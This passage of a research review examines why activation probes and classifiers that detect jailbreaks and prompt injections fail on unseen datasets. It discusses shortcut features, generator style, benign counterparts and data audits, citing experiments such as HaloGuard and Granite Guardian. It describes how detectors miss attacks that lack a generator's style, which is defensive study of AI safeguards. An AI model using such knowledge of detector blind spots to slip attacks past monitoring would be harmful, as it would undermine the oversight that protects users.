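The Llama probe ranked a randomly chosen harmless prompt above a randomly chosen attack about 0.4% of the time in cross-validation and 8.8% of the time on unseen datasets.

The drop in accuracy varied greatly between datasets. The next table compares accuracy on new prompts from each dataset when the training data included other prompts from that dataset and when it included none. The two columns use different samples, so small differences between them don't mean much.

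| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset absent |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks, hijacked instructions and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | Password extraction | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Enron | Ordinary emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | Attacks and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The false-positive rate on Enron emails, all of which are harmless, rose from 0.8% to 17.4% when the training data did not include them. A company that used this detector on its email could get many false alarms that cross-validation would not reveal. Results also depended on the model that supplied the activations. When InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections, was left out of training, a probe on Llama caught 98.9% of its attacks and one on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

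Part of the explanation is that many of the datasets have only one label. After Fomin merged two similar collections, he had 17 datasets, six entirely malicious and five entirely harmless. For those 11, any feature that identifies the dataset also identifies the label. But even on five datasets with a real mixture of labels, accuracy was 12.5 points lower when the dataset was left out of training.

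Some of the measured drop in AUC may come from pooling scores from different probes. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation trains a separate probe for each dataset, and the 0.912 is the AUC for all their scores combined. If one probe generally gives higher scores than another, pooling can put prompts in the wrong order even when each probe works well on its own. The best thresholds did vary widely between the probes. Pooling can't explain the falls in accuracy for individual datasets, although better thresholds might reduce some of them.

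### Features that depend on one dataset

To see what the probes had learned, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognizable concept. The one for Llama has 131,072 features, with about 47 active on an average token. He trained a linear classifier on these features, then trained it again without each dataset and calculated each feature's retention:

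$$r_j=\min_i\frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Here *w<sub>j</sub>* is the weight of feature *j* when the classifier trains on everything, and *w<sub>j</sub>*<sup>(−*i*)</sup> is its weight without dataset *i*. Retention is the lowest ratio of the second weight to the first. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 with all the data, and weights of 1.9, 2.1 and 0.3 when each of three datasets is left out in turn. The ratios are 0.95, 1.05 and 0.15, so its retention is 0.15, which means that most of its weight depended on a single dataset.

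Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was 0.5 or lower. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama (28%) and 22 on Gemma (44%). Raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the share from 14% to 56%. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active much more often on attacks than on harmless prompts, so checking only whether a feature separates the two classes would have missed them.

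However, low retention doesn't prove that a feature is useless. If only one dataset contains attempts to extract a password, a feature for password extraction will lose most of its weight when that dataset is removed, even though it might be a good sign of an attack. The largest group of shortcuts on Llama did come from Mosscap, the main password dataset. The formula identifies features that depend on one source, but someone still has to work out whether they reflect a real tactic or an accident of the data.

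### Standard corrections and why they failed

Seven standard corrections made little difference. The table shows how each one changed the overall result on unseen datasets, in percentage points. The last correction used Gemma, and the others used Llama.

| Correction | Change |
|---|---:|
| Training against a second classifier that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
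| Giving prompts from small datasets much more weight | −1.0 |
| Giving prompts from small datasets somewhat more weight | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing attacks and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Setting 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

The second classifier's small benefit was inconsistent across training runs. Fomin tuned these methods only moderately, so better settings may exist, but none of the results came near to closing the gap.

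The most informative failure came from removing the dataset's identity from the activations, which raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one set of email attacks but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect on average, so the directions that identify datasets seem to overlap with those that help detect attacks. This overlap makes sense when datasets differ in how dangerous their prompts are, because a prompt's resemblance to a password attack is evidence of both its source and its harm.

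Deleting the 14 shortcuts on Llama changed AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. His experiments show that accuracy falls on unseen datasets and that some important features depend on particular datasets. A separate classifier could also identify the dataset from the autoencoder's features with 96.6% accuracy. It is reasonable to infer that the detector does badly on new datasets because it has learned to recognize the old ones, but the experiments don't show this directly.

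### What a dataset's identity includes

The fall from 0.996 to 0.912 doesn't by itself show the effect of generator style, because leaving out a dataset changes more than the generator. Datasets also differ in topic, format, language, the tactics they include, and who collected and wrote them. An email looks different from a password game whether a person or a model wrote it. There would probably still be a gap if people had written every prompt.

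Another of Fomin's tests shows how much topic and attack type can matter. When he left AdvBench and HarmBench out of training one at a time, the probe caught 71.1% of their harmful requests overall. When he left out both, it caught 44.6%. Training on one had helped the probe recognize requests from the other. Leaving out one dataset can therefore be too easy a test if a similar one remains in training.

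Memorized test prompts can also cause a drop in performance. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) examined ten published detectors from seven organizations and reports a 57.2% fall on new prompts not taken from public benchmarks. It suggests that benchmark prompts may have been in the training data, which could cause such a drop even if the detectors had never learned a generator's style.

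### Tests that leave out the generator

Hardly any published studies seem to train a jailbreak detector on one generator's attacks and test it on another's, though related studies have tried parts of this.

*SynthSentry* (2026) leaves out one family of generators at a time, but it aims to find model-written text in training data rather than attacks. For three of the families, AUC changed by +0.031, +0.017 and −0.080. These differences mean little because each test used only 12 clean and 12 generated documents, and repeating a test with a different random seed could change AUC by 0.05 to 0.15. The paper says that it can't separate a real effect from noise.

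*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) gives better evidence on whether the choice of generator matters. Four language models each wrote both positive and negative training conversations, so a model's style couldn't give away the label, and the resulting probes were tested on data from other sources. For a probe that detects harmful replies, the final AUC was between 0.87 and 0.89 whichever model had written the data. Probes of the same kind trained on real examples from the test sources reached at least 0.98.

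The choice mattered much more for a probe that checks whether a reply follows the user's instructions. With detailed directions to the generator, AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.93. A generator's data can therefore be fine for detecting one thing and poor for another, even without a style shortcut. The experiment didn't test the usual problem with generated jailbreaks, which is that models write only the harmful examples.

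McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) report encouraging results in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, where they trained probes to recognize conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. GPT-4o wrote both the high-stakes and low-stakes training examples. The researchers tested the probes on six other datasets, five of them from natural sources such as medical conversations. The best type of probe had a mean AUC above 0.95 on the samples used for development, and the probes also transferred well to the final tests.

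The filtering may have helped. Some of GPT-4o's first examples could be classified from words such as "minor" or "trivial", so McKenzie and colleagues used a simple word-counting classifier to find and remove them. Even so, their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate. Adding just 32 examples from the kind of data the probe would be used on improved the results, which suggests that the synthetic data had left something out.

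These conversations weren't jailbreaks, and GPT-4o also labelled the test data. The researchers checked some of its labels by hand and mostly agreed with them, so the labelling is probably not a major problem. The result shows that a detector trained only on generated text can work on human text, but not that it would still work if people had written one class of the training data and a generator the other.

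Text is on-policy if the monitored model wrote it and off-policy if it came from elsewhere. Anthropic describes a hypothesis that lie detectors fail on new kinds of lies because off-policy examples taught them the wrong features. *testing few shot coup probes*, an undated forum post, reports an experiment with the same kind of imbalance as the two-feature example. One probe learned from 313 on-policy harmless examples, 308 off-policy malicious ones and 5 on-policy malicious ones. It did worse than a probe trained on five on-policy examples of each class.

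The larger dataset probably let the probe separate the classes by who had written the text. This happened when the probe averaged over only the first five tokens of each response. When it averaged over all the tokens, the problem disappeared for one of the hidden behaviours tested. Extra data from another source can therefore make a detector worse, but the effect can also depend on which tokens the detector averages over.

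### An experiment that would isolate style

To isolate style, a researcher would keep the goals and tactics the same and change only the writer. Several people and several generators would each write an attack for every brief in a shared set, with briefs such as "get the ending of this novel by claiming to be its proofreader". Reviewers would check that each attack kept its brief's goal and tactic. If any attack did not, the researcher would drop that brief for all writers, because otherwise a difference between writers might only reflect how well they followed instructions.

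The researcher would then train a separate detector on each writer's attacks, always with the same harmless prompts, and test it on every writer's attacks. The test briefs should be absent from training, for the same reason that developers split data by seed. Each detector also needs the same false-positive rate on ordinary prompts. Suppose the detection rates for one generator and a group of people are as follows:

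| | Generator's attacks | People's attacks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trained on the generator's attacks | 95% | 60% |
| Trained on people's attacks | 80% | 75% |

The first detector does 35 points worse on people's attacks, but not all of this gap is due to style. People's attacks may be harder to detect, since the second detector also does 5 points worse on them. A fairer measure compares the average when training and test attacks have the same writer, (95 + 75) ÷ 2 = 85%, with the average when they have different writers, (60 + 80) ÷ 2 = 70%. Having the same writer adds 15 points here. This comparison largely cancels out differences in how hard each writer's attacks are to detect and how useful each training set is overall.

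Evaluators would also need to measure false positives on harmless prompts written by the same generator, since a detector that relies on style should flag many of them. In *SingGuard-NSFA*, each generator already writes harmless examples that share surface features with the risky ones, although the paper uses them for training.

One person's attacks would also have a recognizable style, so the human group should be fairly large. Its members shouldn't use chatbots to draft their attacks. The generators should come from different families. Sun and colleagues could tell four sizes of Qwen2.5 apart only 59.8% of the time, compared with 96.3% for four models from different companies. A detector trained on one size of Qwen might do well on another because their styles are similar.

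The test data in *Beyond AUROC* already includes three versions of a persuasion tactic, each written by a different generator. Adding versions written by people would be a relatively easy way to start, provided that all the versions covered the same goals.

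## Training data that makes style less informative

A feature that is equally common in attacks and harmless prompts can't help a detector tell them apart. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so its logarithm is 0 and it adds nothing to the score. A developer who can't remove the generator's style from the attacks can put the same style into the harmless prompts, which reduces false alarms on harmless prompts written that way, or add attacks that lack the style, which reduces missed attacks.

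### Why one remedy is not enough

In the earlier two-feature detector example, 95% of generated text and 5% of human text show the generator's style. Suppose 80% of attacks and 20% of harmless prompts also contain the intent cue, regardless of who wrote them. The table shows how the detector's errors depend on who wrote the training data.

| Training attacks | Harmless training prompts | Human attacks flagged | Human harmless prompts flagged | Generated harmless prompts flagged |
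|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All generated | All human | 5% | 5% | 95% |
| All generated | Half generated | 4% | 1% | 19% |
| Half generated | All human | 81% | 24% | 96% |
| Half generated | Half generated | 80% | 20% | 20% |

Adding generated harmless prompts to the training data greatly reduces false alarms on text in the generator's style, but the detector still misses nearly all human-written attacks. It misses them because the absence of that style is still strong evidence that a prompt is harmless. Only 5% of the training attacks lack the style, compared with 50% of the harmless prompts. More than five sixths of the harmless prompts would have to be generated before the detector flagged a human-written attack for its intent cue. Adding human-written attacks to the training data fixes the misses, but the false alarms remain.

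Even when style is balanced overall, it can still reveal the label in combination with something else. If the library's generator writes every attack as a proofreader story and every harmless prompt as a plain question, both classes share the generator's style, but the proofreader still separates them. A better harmless counterpart would keep the proofreader and the deadline, and ask how to mark a spelling correction in the margin.

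### Harmless prompts with alarming words

Detectors learn to rely on alarming words, as they do on style, when harmless training prompts rarely contain them. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject, a test of harmless prompts containing trigger words typical of prompt injections, and found that existing detectors flagged them too readily. The paper calls this over-defence and offers a detector trained to reduce it. NotInject may understate the problem in specialized fields such as healthcare and finance, because it may not cover the range of harmless prompts that people write there.

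Later work found the same weakness in other kinds of detector, including the probes in Wang et al. (2025) and the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash in Kramár et al. (2026).

In WildTeaming, training on harmless examples prevented most refusals of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. This is the clearest evidence that benign counterparts help, but the experiment measured a chat model's refusals, and a separate detector might not improve as much.

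### Granite Guardian: the same generators but different tactics

Padhi and colleagues used the same two models, Mixtral-8x7B and Mixtral-8x22B, to write both harmful and harmless prompts for IBM's Granite Guardian detectors. The harmless prompts fall into ten categories from XSTest, a public test of excessive refusals. These categories include words with two meanings, figures of speech and questions about historical events. A typical harmless prompt is a question about how to smash a tennis ball.

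The harmful prompts started as plain requests based on a detailed list of risks. The same Mixtral models then rewrote them with 24 attack strategies, using either one or three at a time. The researchers don't describe rewriting the harmless prompts this way. Because both classes came from the same models, general style should be less informative about the label, but a detector could still infer the label from role-play or a split request. The harmful class also included attacks produced by automated search, which have no harmless equivalent in the data.

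Padhi and colleagues tested the detectors on a pool of public benchmarks of harmful prompts and responses. These are the detection rates, in per cent, at three fixed false-positive rates:

| Detector | 10% false positives | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Granite Guardian 8B | 67.6 | 29.0 | 7.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 64.8 | 32.0 | 3.3 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 50.4 | 18.5 | 2.1 |

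The larger model had the best overall AUC in the comparison, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it caught less than a third of the harmful items, slightly worse than Llama Guard 3. At its default threshold it caught 73.5% of them, but its precision of 78.1% implies a false-positive rate of roughly 14%, which is too high for a detector that blocks prompts automatically.

When instructed to look for jailbreaks, the detector caught every jailbreak in ToxicChat. Padhi and colleagues give no false-positive rate for that setting, so it is hard to know how useful the result is. They used XSTest's categories to generate the harmless training prompts, which makes the XSTest-based part of the evaluation less independent than the rest. None of these results shows how much the benign counterparts contributed, because the detectors compared also differ in their base models and other training data.

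### HaloGuard: a counterpart for every kind of harm

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) uses counterparts much more systematically. Like Anthropic's classifiers, its detector learns from synthetic data based on written rules. The rules divide harmful requests into 2,416 narrow subcategories, and the developers require a harmless counterpart for each one.

The generator receives a real prompt as an example of style and writes a harmful request and a harmless counterpart in a single call. The two share a topic, a tone and some of the alarming vocabulary but differ in intent. For example, the harmful request might be for instructions on committing arson, and its counterpart might be a question about how investigators recognize it. The developers then apply the same disguises to both kinds of request, including role-play, claims of authority, encodings and unusual formatting. Because models tend to write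 longer prompts than requested, the developers ask for shorter prompts than they want. They also have a model rewrite some prompts to sound less polished.

The finished dataset has about 1.26 million prompts, of which 35.0% are harmful, 47.9% are harmless but close to a harmful subcategory, and 17.2% cover everyday subjects. The developers keep a harmful prompt, its counterpart and all their variants and translations in the same split.

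The harmless counterparts could introduce a new shortcut. The developers write each one from one of nine legitimate angles, such as history, law or journalism, and build it around real cases, agencies or statutes. A detector might learn to classify any prompt that mentions a court case as harmless. Applying educational and research pretexts to the harmful prompts should make this less likely, but the developers would need attacks with convincing legal or historical detail to test whether it does.

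The smaller HaloGuard model, with 0.8 billion parameters, had an average detection rate of 90.5% and a false-positive rate of 4.3% on seven English benchmarks. Its mean F1 was 90.9, compared with 87.0 for the best competing detector, which has 7 billion parameters. The larger HaloGuard model, with 4 billion parameters, had a mean F1 of about 92. Its false-positive rate is 3.5% in one of the paper's tables and 4.7% in another, so it is unclear whether it raises fewer false alarms than the smaller model.

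The benchmarks are also less independent of the training data than they look. The developers took style examples from the training portions of WildGuard, ToxicChat and two Aegis datasets, and the test portions of those datasets are four of the seven benchmarks. Of the other three, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests contain only harmful prompts, so only OpenAI's moderation dataset tests false positives on an apparently unfamiliar source. HaloGuard still had some advantage there, with an F1 of 83.7 for the smaller model and 87.4 for the larger one, compared with 81.0 for the best competitor.

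The developers reviewed 1,420 of the detector's errors and concluded that 77% of the apparent misses were harmless prompts that the benchmark had mislabelled as harmful. Only 3% of the false alarms had wrong labels. The developers judged the errors by their own rules, which favours their detector, but their finding that nearly all the false alarms were real mistakes is convincing because it goes against their interest.

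### When language becomes a shortcut

HaloGuard's translations give an example of a one-sided feature. In an early version, the developers translated only the harmful prompts, so the detector learned to treat non-Latin writing as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with almost complete confidence. The developers then translated the harmless counterparts too, covering 46 languages in total.

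This reduced the problem but did not solve it. The table shows the smaller model's results by language group and the share of harmful prompts in each group's training data, all as percentages.

| Language group | Harmful share of training data | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 45.4 | 99.7 | 22.1 |
| European and Semitic | 26.7 | 99.0 | 16.2 |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 25.4 | 98.6 | 22.5 |
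| Arabic-script | 27.7 | 98.0 | 22.9 |
| Southeast Asian | 30.1 | 91.3 | 62.7 |
| Indic | 28.7 | 94.2 | 68.5 |

These results probably come from PolyGuardPrompts, a public benchmark the developers used, although they present them as results from their own multilingual test. The overall averages match a simple mean over the benchmark's 17 languages. If the results do come from there, Thai is the only Southeast Asian language tested and Hindi the only Indic one. The English false-positive rate of 22.1% is also worrying because it is about five times the average on the seven English benchmarks, although the detector also caught more of the harmful prompts.

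The developers' data doesn't support their explanation that a shortage of harmful examples caused the false alarms in the Indic and Southeast Asian groups. Three other groups have an even smaller share of harmful examples and far fewer false alarms, and such a shortage would normally make a detector flag less. Poor translations are another possible cause, but the published results don't show whether they are responsible. A bigger detector doesn't solve the problem, since the larger model still flagged 52.6% of harmless prompts in the Southeast Asian group and 60.7% in the Indic group.

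### Using several generators

A developer can also spread the attacks across several generators so that no single style dominates. This is less effective if people still write all the harmless prompts.

Suppose each generator has a habit that appears in 90% of its own texts and 2% of everyone else's. If one generator writes all the training attacks, 10% of attacks and 98% of harmless prompts lack its habit, a ratio of about 0.10. If five generators with independent habits write them, 9.2% of attacks and 90.4% of harmless prompts lack all five habits, which is still a ratio of about 0.10. A detector that has learned all five habits will therefore give their absence just as much weight as before as evidence that a human-written attack is harmless.

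Using several generators helps only if some of their habits then appear in too few examples for the detector to learn. A large dataset may still contain enough examples of every habit. Sun and colleagues' classifier had little trouble learning the styles of five models at once. Generators also share features, such as complete sentences and correct spelling, so adding more generators won't remove these. Models from one family, like the two Mixtral models behind Granite Guardian, probably share more.

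It is safer for every generator to write the same ratio of attacks to harmless prompts. HaloGuard's developers follow this principle in translation. They use different models for different groups of languages, but the same model translates both a harmful prompt and its counterpart.

More generators may still provide more varied content, which is a good reason to use them. But no published experiment seems to compare one generator with several for a jailbreak detector using the same amount of data, so the effect on detection and false positives is unknown.

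### Teaching a generator to imitate human attacks

Training on attacks written by people is the most direct way to fix misses caused by style, but such attacks are scarce. Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, trained a generator to imitate a limited set of human attacks, though these were not jailbreaks. Their main task was natural language inference, where a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

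Sinha and colleagues used a dataset of sentences people had written that fooled a classifier. Researchers had then trained stronger classifiers and collected two more rounds of attacks. Sinha and colleagues trained their generator only on the first round, which has about 16,900 attacks, and tested whether its output helped a classifier on the later rounds.

They tried two ways to imitate the attacks. Direct imitation fine-tunes the generator to write the attacking sentence from the other sentence and the correct label. Guided imitation adds a small classifier that uses the generator's activations to steer each word towards the intended label. It often recombines phrases from known attacks. For instance, it combined a sentence about population growth in Nassau County with one about the Crystal Mountain resort to produce a claim about population growth in Crystal Mountain.

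The table shows the classifier's accuracy in per cent. Random guessing among the three answers would be right about a third of the time.

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2, unseen | Round 3, unseen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human attacks from round 1 | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 |
| Plus word substitutions | 24.1 | 27.9 | 30.3 |
| Plus guided imitation of ordinary examples | 33.9 | 33.7 | 33.5 |
| Plus direct imitation of the attacks | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
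| Plus guided imitation of the attacks | 50.1 | 43.4 | 39.9 |

Training on imitations of the human attacks raised accuracy by 7 to 11 points on the unseen rounds. Imitations of ordinary examples, made with the same method, raised it much less, so the improvement came from the attacks and not just from having more data. Substituting words in the attacks made the classifier worse on two of the three rounds. Accuracy was still low, and the training also reduced accuracy on the ordinary versions of the task.

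The evidence is weaker for hate speech. AUC on the latest round rose from 0.77 to 0.79 with guided imitation, but the standard error was about 0.02, so the increase could be due to chance.

The usual measures of quality did not predict which generated attacks would be useful. Word substitution had the highest attack success rate but did not help. Direct imitation helped even though only 39% of its sampled examples were correctly labeled, compared with 51% for word substitution and 78% for guided imitation. Sinha and colleagues have no explanation for this surprising result. Skipping label checks would still be risky for jailbreak developers, because GRAID's results got worse without them.

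A generator trained on 1,024 human attacks improved accuracy on both later rounds, while one trained on 500 improved it only on round 3. In both cases, the classifier had already learned from all 16,900 attacks. The experiment therefore shows that a generator can learn from about 1,000 attacks, but not that a developer with only 1,000 would get the same benefit.

These results may not carry over to jailbreaks, for two reasons. First, the human attackers wrote examples of every label, so the generator did too, and its style alone couldn't reveal the label. A jailbreak developer who imitates only the attacks would lose this advantage. Second, Sinha and colleagues used attacks that people had already written against other classifiers, so nobody had tried to get past the improved one. Human-like generation is promising for jailbreak detectors, but it still needs to be tested on later human jailbreaks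 at a fixed false-positive rate.

### Retraining on real traffic

JailbreaksOverTime tests jailbreak detectors on later data. Piet and colleagues retrained a detector weekly over ten months of dated prompts. At the same false-positive rate, it caught more jailbreaks than it did without retraining, whether people or the detector itself supplied the new labels.

This is the best evidence that updating a detector with recent attacks keeps it accurate, but it is weaker evidence about style. Most of the dataset's jailbreaks are recombined templates and its harmless prompts come from WildChat, so a detector could still tell them apart by differences between the sources. An experiment on style would need to compare the same detector trained with and without attacks written entirely by people.

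Self-labelling also can't correct a style shortcut the detector already has, because the detector will label attacks that lack the generator's style as harmless. Developers who use this method should therefore have people label some of the prompts that the detector labels harmless, especially those that got a harmful answer.

### Auditing the data before training

Before training the detector, a developer can check for obvious shortcuts by testing whether a simple classifier can predict the label from features that should be unrelated to intent, such as length, punctuation, formatting or source. If it can, the detector can probably use those features too.

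The classifier's score needs a baseline, because even meaningless features can appear to predict the label by chance. A permutation test provides one:

1. Train the simple classifier on the surface features and measure its AUC on prompts from unseen seeds.
2. Shuffle the labels, then train and test the classifier again.
3. Repeat the shuffling many times to see what scores chance can produce.
4. Compare the original score with the shuffled ones.

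If *b* of *B* shuffled datasets score at least as high as the original, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{b+1}{B+1}$$

Suppose a classifier using length and punctuation has an AUC of 0.71, and none of 999 datasets with shuffled labels gives an AUC above 0.54. The p-value is 0.001, and the developer should find out what differs between the classes. If the data consists of matched pairs, the developer should swap labels only within pairs. If all the variants of a seed share a label, the developer should shuffle labels between seeds and keep each seed's variants together, because otherwise the range of chance scores will be too narrow.

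*Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of audit in its design for a model that sorts court communications. Most of the training data is generated, which creates a similar problem. The audit's classifier uses only metadata, text length and whether certain phrases appear, and it must predict no better than it does with shuffled labels. The researchers also plant artificial shortcuts to check that the audit can detect them. If the seed material fails the audit, they rewrite it.

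Some surface features are legitimate evidence. If an institution is not a party to a case, a message about that case probably doesn't concern it. Antunes and colleagues let such a feature predict only the relevant label. They check that, among examples sharing the feature, other metadata can't predict the label but the full text can. A jailbreak developer could treat encoding the same way. Encoded text may well be more common in attacks, but among encoded prompts, length shouldn't predict which ones are harmful.

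An audit that includes all the words will find legitimate evidence as well as shortcuts, and someone has to tell them apart. On real legal documents, the finished model by Antunes and colleagues agreed with an existing classifier 91.2% of the time, while a simple word-counting method reached 90.2%. The word-counting method may not have relied on shortcuts, since an appeal and a court judgment naturally use different words. Harmful requests also contain words that are real evidence of harm.

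An audit might reveal an imbalance like the one in HaloGuard's published figures, where English prompts make up about 48% of the harmful training data but only 31% of the harmless data. Classifying prompts only by whether they are in English would therefore give an AUC of about 0.59. The effect is small, but with over a million prompts it is far too large to be chance. Yet the detector's worst false alarms are in Indic and Southeast Asian languages, whereas this imbalance would suggest English. After an audit finds an imbalance, the developer still has to test whether it affects the detector.

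Fixing an imbalance by discarding prompts can remove a lot of training data. Suppose that 70% of attacks and 30% of harmless prompts are long. Discarding prompts until both classes are half long and half short would remove 40% of the data. It could also remove most examples of tactics that need long prompts, such as many-shot attacks, which would make the detector catch fewer of them. Writing long harmless counterparts would keep those attacks in the data.

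Antunes and colleagues compare their finished model with other methods, so their results don't show how much the audit helped. They also acknowledge that removing known shortcuts can't make synthetic data realistic. For jailbreak detectors, the audit is sensible and takes little work, but its effect on detection and false positives hasn't been tested. It may be more useful for deciding what data to write than for correcting a finished collection, since balancing and reweighting existing data barely helped in Fomin's experiments.
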